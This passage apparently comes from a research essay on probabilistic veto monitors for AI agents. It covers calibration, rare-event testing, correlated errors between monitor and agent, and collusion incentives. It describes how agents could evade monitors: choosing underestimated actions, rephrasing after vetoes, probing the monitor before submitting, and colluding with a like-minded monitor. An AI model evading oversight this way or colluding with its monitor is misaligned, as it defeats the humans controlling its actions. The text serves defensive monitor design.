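A veto monitor that works by estimated probability needs a number that engineers can compare with what happens. Few of these systems provide one:

| System | Output | Can its output be tested as a harm probability? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Whether a rule applies | No |
| ShieldAgent | Safe or unsafe, from an internal score | No, the score measures agreement with rules |
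| ProbGuard | Probability of reaching an unsafe state | Yes |
| Vanguard | One of three labels | No |
| Claude Code's monitor | Allow or block | No |
| Codex's reviewer | Approve or deny | No |

Engineers can measure the miss rate and false veto rate of a system that gives only labels, but they can't change its threshold for a more serious harm or tell a close decision from a clear one. For example, Vanguard's middle label covers any real possibility of harm that falls short of certainty, so actions with a 5% risk and a 60% risk can receive the same label. In the published tests, Vanguard blocked only actions labelled unsafe, so it would have allowed both.

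A designer can get a risk score from a language model in two simple ways. One is to ask for the probability of harm as a percentage. The other is to ask whether the action would cause harm, yes or no, and use the probability of "yes" as the score, since the model computes a probability for each possible next word. Either score can differ from the actual probability of harm. For example, a model can be 99% likely to answer "yes" for a type of command that causes harm one time in ten.

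Keeping the estimate separate from the decision also helps. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study in which language models reviewed software patches and ordinary code applied a threshold based on how bad each kind of error was considered. When wrongly accepting a patch counted as no worse than wrongly rejecting one, the system accepted 58–68% of patches and reduced the average loss. When wrong acceptance counted as ten times worse, every version of the system rejected every patch. Vaughan considers this correct, because the reviewers couldn't distinguish good patches from bad ones well enough to justify accepting any. Lu and Bengio propose a similar separation, in which a predictor estimates the chances that a patch will fix a flaw, interrupt a service or open a new weakness, and other software compares these estimates with set limits.

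ProbGuard comes closest to this among the systems in the table, but its probability estimates still need testing. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call them well calibrated, but their experiments measure warning times, false alarms and unsafe outcomes rather than calibration. To support the claim, they would need to check whether, for example, about 10% of the cases in which the monitor predicted a 10% chance of harm ended in harm.

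## Testing whether small probabilities are accurate

A monitor is calibrated if its estimates match how often harm occurs. This is fairly easy to check for predictions of 10%, but a veto monitor mostly has to estimate probabilities of 1% or less. At that level, a test may contain no cases of harm, and a serious error in the estimates hardly affects the usual statistics. Even the ideal predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe needs calibration tests, because it can make unintentional errors.

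### Why the average hides the tail

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Testers group actions by score and, for each group, find the gap between the average score and the share of actions that caused harm. They then average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose a monitor scores a million actions and estimates the probability of harm correctly for 999,000 of them. The other 1,000 have a true harm probability of 0.1, but the monitor gives them 0.001. Each of these estimates is off by 0.099, but together they add only about 0.0001 to the average error over all million actions. The 1,000 actions cause about 100 harms, while the monitor predicted one. With a veto threshold of 0.01, the monitor allows all 1,000 actions when it should have vetoed them.

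Grouping actions by score can hide even this small error. Suppose instead that the 1,000 actions share their score of 0.001 with 99,000 others that can do no harm. The monitor predicts 100 harms for the whole group and about 100 occur, so the group looks well calibrated. Testers would find the problem only if they split the group by a feature that distinguishes the dangerous actions, such as whether a command touches the order database.

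### Tests aimed at the tail

The simplest remedy is to check the most severe cases separately. Testers pick out the actions that could do the most damage, add up the monitor's probabilities for them, and compare the total with the number that caused harm. They have to choose these actions without regard to outcome, because if they looked only at actions that ended in harm, every estimate below 100% would seem too low, including the correct ones.

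Weather forecasters have a similar problem with storms. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes two checks for forecasts of a quantity, such as rainfall, above a high limit. One is whether the quantity exceeds the limit as often as predicted, and the other is whether the excesses are as large as predicted.

Suppose a monitor forecasts how long each change to a server will take an online shop offline. Over 10,000 changes, its probabilities of an outage longer than an hour add up to 4, but 12 such outages occur, so it has underestimated their frequency by a factor of three. For each of the 12, the forecast also implies a cutoff that the outage has a 25% chance of exceeding, given that it lasts more than an hour. About three of the 12 should exceed their cutoffs. If nine do, long outages last longer than the monitor predicts. For a yes-or-no harm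 event, only the frequency check applies.

Allen and colleagues applied their checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for central Europe. They compared two ways of correcting the raw forecasts, one using a standard logistic distribution and the other a distribution designed for extremes. Both seemed reliable by the ordinary checks, but the logistic version badly underestimated heavy rain. It still did about 1% better on the usual average score, so a forecaster relying on that score would have chosen it despite this flaw.

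That score was a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Proper rules can differ greatly in how they penalize mistakes. The table shows how much greater the expected penalty is for each of two opposite errors than for the correct estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses the third rule, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate.

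| Scoring rule | True probability 0.1, estimate 0.001 | True probability 0.001, estimate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Logarithmic | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Itakura–Saito | 94 | 3.6 |

Squared error penalises missing a danger and exaggerating one equally, which rarely suits a veto monitor. The Itakura–Saito rule penalises the missed danger 26 times as heavily as the exaggerated one, but it gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a rule that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates.

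No scoring rule can replace a separate check of the tail. Allen and colleagues explain that, for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution, and they prove that combining several rules doesn't solve this.

Designers can also train a model to be accurate in the tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three kinds of model on British wind speeds. None of them, including the more flexible ones, was calibrated for extreme winds. Adding a penalty for errors in the tail helped, but made the forecasts worse overall. This trade is often acceptable for a veto monitor. If the threshold is 1%, the monitor will block a dangerous action whether it estimates the probability of harm at 30% or 40%, but it will allow the action if it estimates 0.5% instead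 of 2%.

### How well calibrated language-model guards are

Researchers have mostly tested language-model guards, which label text or actions as safe or unsafe, by their average calibration error, and many guards do badly even on that measure. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found average errors above 10% for WildGuard and MF-Judge, two of the better guards. The error also varied greatly between datasets, and several guards made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence.

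Some newer guards have smaller errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an error of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard was among the best at telling safe text from unsafe, but its probabilities were less reliable, so accurate labels don't guarantee accurate probabilities. The paper also measures how often each guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence, which is more informative for a veto monitor because a small change to the threshold won't correct such errors.

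Letting a guard reason before it answers can make its scores less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a reasoning guard for images and text with one that gives only a label. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, and a single adjustment to all its scores reduced this to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, probably because its reasoning had determined the answer before it gave a verdict. With its false veto rate limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful cases.

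A good benchmark result may not carry over to ordinary use, where harm is usually much rarer. Suppose half the cases in a benchmark are harmful, and a perfectly calibrated monitor gives an action a score of 0.99. The odds of harm are then 99 to 1. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful in ordinary use, and harmful actions look the same there as in the benchmark, as do harmless ones, the same evidence gives odds of 99 × 1/9,999, or a harm probability of about 1%. A company that wants to veto at 1% would therefore have to set the cut-off at a benchmark score of about 0.99. The monitor's performance would then depend on small differences between scores from 0.99 to 1, which barely affect the average calibration error.

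### How many trials a small probability needs

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no harm. If the true harm probability were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit. At any higher rate, the testers would have seen at least one harm with more than 95% probability. Showing that a rate is below 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without harm, and more if any harm occurs:

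| Harms seen | 95% upper limit | Trials needed for a limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

A good system can easily fail the strictest version of this test. If its true rate of harm is 0.00005, half the permitted rate, 30,000 trials will contain at least one harm 78% of the time.

The same rule applies to the miss rate, where each harmful proposal counts as one trial. Even if Anthropic's monitor had caught all 52 real actions that overstepped users' wishes, the upper limit on its miss rate would have been nearly 6%.

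Trials are often not independent. Thirty thousand commands may come from only 300 sessions. If the commands in a session tend to go wrong together, the 30,000 commands may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials.

A vetoed command never runs, so testers can use live records to check only the estimates that fell below the veto threshold. They can check some of the higher estimates by running vetoed commands on a copy of the server.

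Testing takes too long for the gravest harms. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail at most about once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli argue that combining several separately written programs, each with a failure rate high enough to measure, gives a tiny failure rate only if the programs fail independently. They add that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. A claim of one harm in a billion actions therefore has to rest partly on something other than trials, such as a proof or a physical limit on what the agent can do.

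### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. Testers make dangerous conditions more common, then give each failure less weight to correct for this.

Suppose a clean-up command loses data 10% of the time when a backup is running and never otherwise, and one run in a thousand coincides with a backup. In ordinary use, it loses data once in 10,000 runs. Testers run it 1,000 times, half of them during backups, and see about 50 losses. Backups are 500 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each loss counts as 1/500, or 0.002. The estimated rate of loss in ordinary use is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate of one in 10,000.

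The method fails if the testers have overlooked another cause. Suppose the command also loses data in 0.03% of runs when no backup is running, making the true rate about 0.0004. The 500 trials without a backup will contain no such loss 86% of the time, and the estimate will then be about a quarter of the true rate. If one loss does occur, it is weighted as about two losses, and the estimate rises to 0.0021, about five times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces many failures.

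In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how likely language models are to give harmful replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations, sampled replies from it, and weighted each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

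Their results also show why a single trial per case is misleading. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it replied to each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it replied to each 10,000 times.

Testers could adapt this method to a veto monitor by having an unsafe version of the agent propose many harmful actions, recording which ones the monitor missed, and weighting each miss by how likely the ordinary agent was to propose that action. This would directly estimate qm, the harm that gets past the monitor. But it requires access to the agent's model weights and a reliable way to judge harm. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

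Stress tests with staged attacks are easier to run but harder to use for estimating how often harm will occur. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can become importance sampling if the testers can calculate the weights. Testers usually can't calculate them. Nobody knows how often an ordinary agent would attempt the attacks that Apollo Research inserted into coding sessions, so the 7% miss rate on those attacks can be used to compare monitors but not to estimate how much harm to expect.

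Another method, multilevel splitting, approaches a rare event in stages. Suppose testers can measure how close a simulated run is to harm. They start 1,000 runs, keep the 100 that come closest, and continue from copies of those to make 1,000 new runs. After six rounds, they reach events with a probability of about one in a million, using about 6,000 runs instead of millions.

Splitting needs a good measure of how close a run is to the harmful event, and there may be no such measure when a command destroys data without warning. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal representations to guide a related method. For one event with a probability near 0.0001, the estimates ranged from about 0.00005 to 0.00013 depending on which representation was used. In many cases the stated error was larger than the estimate.

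### Extrapolating to more cases

A monitor tested on a few thousand proposed actions may later examine millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast what happens at the larger scale. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

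Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that each time the number of queries rises tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability of harm shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 test queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The forecast exponent is then −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The method therefore predicts that some queries in use will be far more dangerous than any in the test, where the highest probability of harm was one in 10,000.

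In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, that share fell to 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Forecasts with this margin of error are useful for a warning but too coarse for choosing between thresholds of 0.5% and 1%. Each forecast also depends on the ten highest values in the test, so a few unusual queries can change it considerably.

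The larger limitation is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their approach, as an agent may do after a veto.

### Estimating from inside the network

Some researchers try to calculate rare probabilities from a network's internal workings, without having to find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton tested this on language models with one, two and four layers by estimating how often a random input would make the model produce a particular word or word fragment. They knew from about 4.3 billion trial runs that the true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

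One method splits the network's internal activations on each run into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial cases from 65,536 real ones, but it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. The method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

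Parulekar and Liu compared these methods with a version of splitting that works on internal activations. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. The recombination method overestimated probabilities, while splitting was closer on average but more erratic. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, splitting performed best on two of the three models and tied for best on the other. When underestimates counted far more, the recombination method performed best. A company that is guarding against grave harm and has a safe fallback may reasonably prefer the recombination method because it errs on the high side.

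Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate small probabilities without running any inputs through the network. They calculate how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. With about as much computation as 5,700 samples would need, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. But they tested simple networks with random, untrained weights and inputs drawn from a known mathematical distribution. A language-model monitor has trained weights, and nobody can write down the distribution of actions that an agent will propose.

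### Agents that find the underestimated actions

A monitor can pass all these tests and still fail with a particular agent, because agents don't choose actions at random. In the group of 100,000 actions with a score of 0.001, for example, 1,000 have a true harm probability of 0.1 and the rest are harmless. An agent that picked from the group at random would cause harm 0.1% of the time, as predicted. But if the dangerous actions are also the fastest, because they skip a backup, an agent trained to finish quickly will choose them and cause harm 10% of the time, even though the monitor's estimates haven't changed. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the monitor or intend any harm.

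If a monitor misses 1% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful proposals passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 proposals it is 95%. Testers must also see 300 harmful proposals blocked, without a miss, to show that the miss rate is below 1%. So if the true rate is at the limit that a test allows, an agent that makes as many harmful proposals as the testers did has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

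Real attempts are less independent than this, but small changes in wording can greatly change how a language model responds. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the most effective rewrite raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. They did not test monitors that judge actions, but a language-model monitor may well have the same weakness.

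Choosing the cut-off more carefully will not remove the problem. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) shows that statistical methods can set an alarm cut-off with a guarantee, but notes that if adversaries can exploit the underlying score, they can exploit the monitor too.

A better response is to count vetoes and stop the agent after a few. Stopping the agent in the example at its third veto cuts the chance that a harmful proposal gets through from 63% to 3%. If the monitor wrongly vetoes 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, this limit would interrupt fewer than 1% of sessions with 100 harmless actions.

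A few vetoes can be strong evidence that an agent is attempting something harmful, because vetoes are rare in ordinary work. Suppose the agent persistently attempts something harmful in one session in 1,000, and the monitor vetoes 99% of its proposals in such a session but only 0.4% in an ordinary one. After one veto, the chance that the session is harmful rises from 0.1% to about 20%. After a second veto in a row, it is 98%. The second figure is too high, because an ordinary agent that rephrases a wrongly vetoed command may well be vetoed again. But the calculation supports handing the session to a person before the agent has tried many variants.

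The count has to cover every way the agent can try again, including new sessions and helper agents, or a limit on each session will achieve little. Designers should also restrict the agent's access to the monitor, since the agent could otherwise test hundreds of commands and submit only the one that passes. Finally, people should review a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed, weighted toward those that could do the most damage. Because the agent selected these actions, they reveal errors that a general test set would miss.

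### When to test again

A monitor's error rates depend on the mix of actions it receives. A monitor that misses 2% of harmful deletions and 20% of harmful uploads has an overall miss rate of 3.8% if 90% of the agent's harmful proposals are deletions and 10% are uploads. If a new version of the agent attempts harmful deletions and uploads equally often, the same monitor's miss rate rises to 11%. Testers who have recorded the miss rate for each type of action can calculate the overall rate for a new mix without new trials, provided the mix includes only types they have tested.

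A company should therefore test again when it replaces or retrains the agent, gives it new tools or permissions, or assigns it a new kind of task. It should also retest after changing the monitor's model, instructions or inputs. Retesting is especially important if the agent's training rewarded it for completing tasks while the monitor was on. Such training favours whatever gets past the monitor, so it can produce the selection effect even if the agent never tries again after a veto.

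Conditions can also drift unintentionally, and Bensalem and colleagues list preserving guarantees during such drift as an open problem. One useful check is to add up the monitor's probabilities for the actions it allows and compare the total with the number of harms that occur. If the total for a month is two expected harms and seven occur, the estimates are very probably too low. If they were correct and the harms were independent, seven or more would occur less than 0.5% of the time.

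This check only works after harm has occurred, so the company also needs earlier signs. A sudden change in the veto rate is one, but it can be ambiguous. If vetoes fall by half after an upgrade, the agent may have become safer, or it may have become better at getting past the monitor. Rerunning the monitor on a fixed set of known harmful proposals would show whether the monitor has changed. People need to review a fresh sample of the agent's proposals to find out whether the agent has changed.

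## Preventing shared errors and collusion between monitor and agent

A monitor that misses 1% of the harmful proposals in a test may miss half of those made by the agent it monitors. Suppose the agent makes a harmful proposal in one task out of 1,000. If the agent and the monitor fail independently, harm gets through in one task out of 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01). If the monitor misses half of the agent's harmful proposals, harm gets through in one task out of 2,000 (0.001 × 0.5).

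A few hard tasks can make a monitor's miss rate much higher in use than in testing. Suppose two tasks in 1,000 involve a dependency that nobody recorded, such as an accounts program that reads a file the agent wants to delete. The agent makes a harmful proposal in 25% of these tasks and in 0.05% of the rest. The monitor misses every harmful proposal that involves an unrecorded dependency and 0.8% of the others. Testers who stage one harmful proposal for each task will measure a miss rate of about 1%, because unrecorded dependencies are rare. In use, the monitor will miss about half of the agent's harmful proposals, because about half of them involve unrecorded dependencies.

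A correlated failure like this is unintentional, whereas in collusion the monitor passes harmful actions because its incentives or goals favour the agent's success. There is much more evidence about correlated failure, some of it from software written long before language models.

### Independently written programs

N-version programming is a way to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the majority decide each output. Its advocates often assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss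 it with each other.

Every program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those cases eight programs failed together.

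The students made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some forgot one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a straight line. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.00004 for a vote among three versions, compared with 0.0007 for a single version, an improvement of 15 to 20 times. If the same programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

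Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students had blamed the result on careless programming. The critics' own study at UCLA had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a vote fails when programs go wrong on the same case, and that different faults can cause this. The UCLA study had not tested whether the programs failed independently, and its 64-page specification prescribed so many details that the programs had little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed another set of programs and also rejected independence.

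Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this argument, but they concluded only that independence did not hold for their problem, and their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Language models have since made extra versions easy to produce, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with the method again. Versions written by similar models may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

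### Errors that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

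For a monitor that decides only whether an action is harmful, a different figure matters, namely how often it is wrong when the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent and the monitor each judge 90% of actions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of actions. A standard measure of shared error counts the agreement beyond this level:

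error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the monitor and agent agree on 94% of actions, the result is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. They disagree on the other 6%, so each is wrong alone on 3% and both are wrong on 7%. The monitor therefore misjudges 70% of the actions that the agent misjudges, compared with 10% of all actions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

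Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after they controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern, which arises because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. The judge therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially related ones, even without deliberate favoritism. These judges are now old, but Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, so newer judges may not be any more independent.

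Estimating the probability of harm is a kind of forecasting, and models seem to share errors in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with errors of equal size reduces the mean squared error by about 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 53% if the correlation is 0.2. Some of the correlation may be unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

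A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but majority voting provides no way to tell which one.

A veto monitor that uses several models can block an action if any one of them flags it, so a harmful action gets through only if all of them miss it. This also produces more false vetoes. If each of 15 models wrongly vetoes 0.4% of harmless actions, the group could wrongly veto up to 6%.

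None of these studies measured how often a monitor misses an agent's harmful proposals, and shared errors on exam questions may not carry over to commands on a server. Still, the shared errors are a reason not to assume by default that a monitor's mistakes are independent of the agent's. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges, which for a veto monitor means testing it on the agent it will watch.

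### A monitor that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear plant has one complex shutdown system and one so simple that it may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby showed that this makes the reliability of the pair much easier to calculate.

Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails when needed. Let p_B be the chance that the simple system contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one has a fault. To be cautious, assume that a faulty simple system always fails when the complex one does. Then

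chance that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because the simple system either has a fault from the start or does not, and learning that the complex system has failed on a difficult case does not make such a fault more likely. If both systems failed occasionally, learning that one had failed would make a failure of the other more likely, because the case would probably be difficult for both.

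The two systems may still have a problem in common, such as a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common cause defeats both:

chance that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

In their example, the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands, the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and C is one in 100,000. The result is about one in 50,000. Half of this comes from C, and more reliable components could not bring the total below one in 100,000.

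The 1% figure means there is a 99% chance that the simple system never fails and a 1% chance that it may be useless whenever the complex system fails. It does not mean that the simple system fails on 1% of demands. A company that installs one such monitor will have either a perfect one or a faulty one, and the formula averages over the two possibilities. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended this work to systems that are only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

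This argument does not work for a language-model monitor. Once testers have seen a monitor miss a harmful action, the chance that it has a fault is 100%, and the formula reduces to C + (1 − C) × p_A, which is no better than having no monitor. The monitor may still prevent a lot of harm, but its builders have to show this by measuring how often it misses the agent's own errors. The argument works for a small program that refuses every command that would write to the order database, because testers can check such a program completely, though it protects only that database.

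A simple monitor can also lose its independence through the way engineers connect it. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but a faulty computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed, and it wrongly classified one as healthy.

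Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had better data. As a result, one mistaken idea of a healthy computer disabled both the fuel system and its monitor. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. A company makes a similar mistake if it lets an agent's own status report decide whether a veto takes effect.

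### Checks that must all work and checks that back each other up

Shared errors do little damage in some systems with several checks and a great deal in others. Bensalem and colleagues analyse checks that each guard against a different danger, as with the care robot's plan, its surroundings and its movements. All of these have to work. But a company may instead use three checks against the same danger, in the hope that at least one will catch it. Suppose the three checks work 99%, 98% and 99.5% of the time:

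| Arrangement | If failures are independent | In the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| All three must work | Safe 96.53% of the time | Safe 96.5% of the time |
| One is enough | Harm gets through 0.0001% of the time | Harm gets through 0.5% of the time |

When all three must work, shared errors make the system safer. With failure rates of 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the system is safe 96.53% of the time if failures are independent (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 = 0.9653). This drops to 96.5% in the worst case, where the failures never coincide, and rises to 98% if they coincide as much as possible.

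If any one of the three checks can block an action and their errors are independent, the miss rate is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.005, or one in a million. In the worst case, the two weaker checks miss every harmful action that the best one misses, so they add nothing. The miss rate is then 0.5%, which is 5,000 times as high.

Bensalem and colleagues say that using one language model for several of their checks would make their estimates too cautious. That is true when all the checks must work, but when checks back each other up, the estimates would not be cautious enough. They also doubt that using a different language model for each check would remove the problem, since leading models share much of their training data and all the checks examine the same plan. They suggest basing the last check on a separate model of the robot's movements.

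### Agents that leave the checking to others

Adding checkers can also make each one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals.

In one task, agents working alone or in teams had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The data provided made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to compromise. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, but only 1 and 5 points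 with the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. After allowing for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points.

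Telling agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions asked them to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety requirements document, and one programmer became responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file.

Teams also did worse on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but their failure to test and fix things clearly explained the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, despite its poor result on sepsis. The study covered only Claude models, and its teams had no separate veto monitor.

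When monitors work in stages, a harmful action may pass all of them without any making an obvious mistake, because each checks only its own part and relies on another to check the whole. Designers can reduce this risk by making one monitor responsible for the final outcome and letting it block any action.

### What makes collusion pay

The agents in these teams were not colluding. In his 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Jean Tirole analysed collusion in an organisation with three parties. A principal, such as a factory owner, hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to report on the agent. The agent's output depends on effort and on conditions the owner cannot observe. When conditions are good, the agent can meet the target with little effort and pretend the work was hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions were good, and can hide this proof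 but not forge it.

Suppose the agent gains $100 if the owner never sees the proof. The agent will then pay the supervisor up to $100 to hide it. If the owner offers $60 for the proof, the agent can offer $80 for silence, and both of them come out ahead. If the owner offers more than $100, the agent cannot afford a bribe that the supervisor would accept. Collusion is therefore unprofitable when

supervisor's reward for reporting ≥ agent's gain from silence

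Tirole showed that the owner loses nothing by considering only contracts that meet this kind of condition. The owner can meet it by paying the supervisor more or by reducing what the agent gains from silence. Making the agent's pay depend less on output would reduce that gain, but it would also give the agent less reason to work hard.

A monitor's training can give it a conflict of interest. Suppose the monitor gains one point whenever the agent completes a task, and loses ten points whenever someone traces harm to an action it allowed. If people trace only one harm in twenty, allowing a harmful action that completes a task gains the monitor one point and loses it half a point on average. Training would then push the monitor towards allowing harmful actions, even if the monitor and agent never communicate. A penalty of more than 20 points would reverse this, but it is simpler not to reward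 the monitor for completed tasks.

Rewarding the monitor is less useful if it already shares a goal with the agent, because it then gains directly from the agent's success. Bengio and colleagues worry that models may pick up human drives by imitating people, and the shared goal could be one of these. If the monitor and the agent are copies of one model, they probably share any such drive.

In Tirole's model, collusion also requires the agent and the supervisor to make a deal. Cutting off communication between an agent and its monitor makes a deal harder, but copies of the same model might not need one, since each could predict what the other would do. Messages can also corrupt a monitor that isn't colluding. Bensalem and colleagues point out that one agent can mislead another through messages that each look harmless, and propose tracing every instruction back to a person who had the authority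 to give it.

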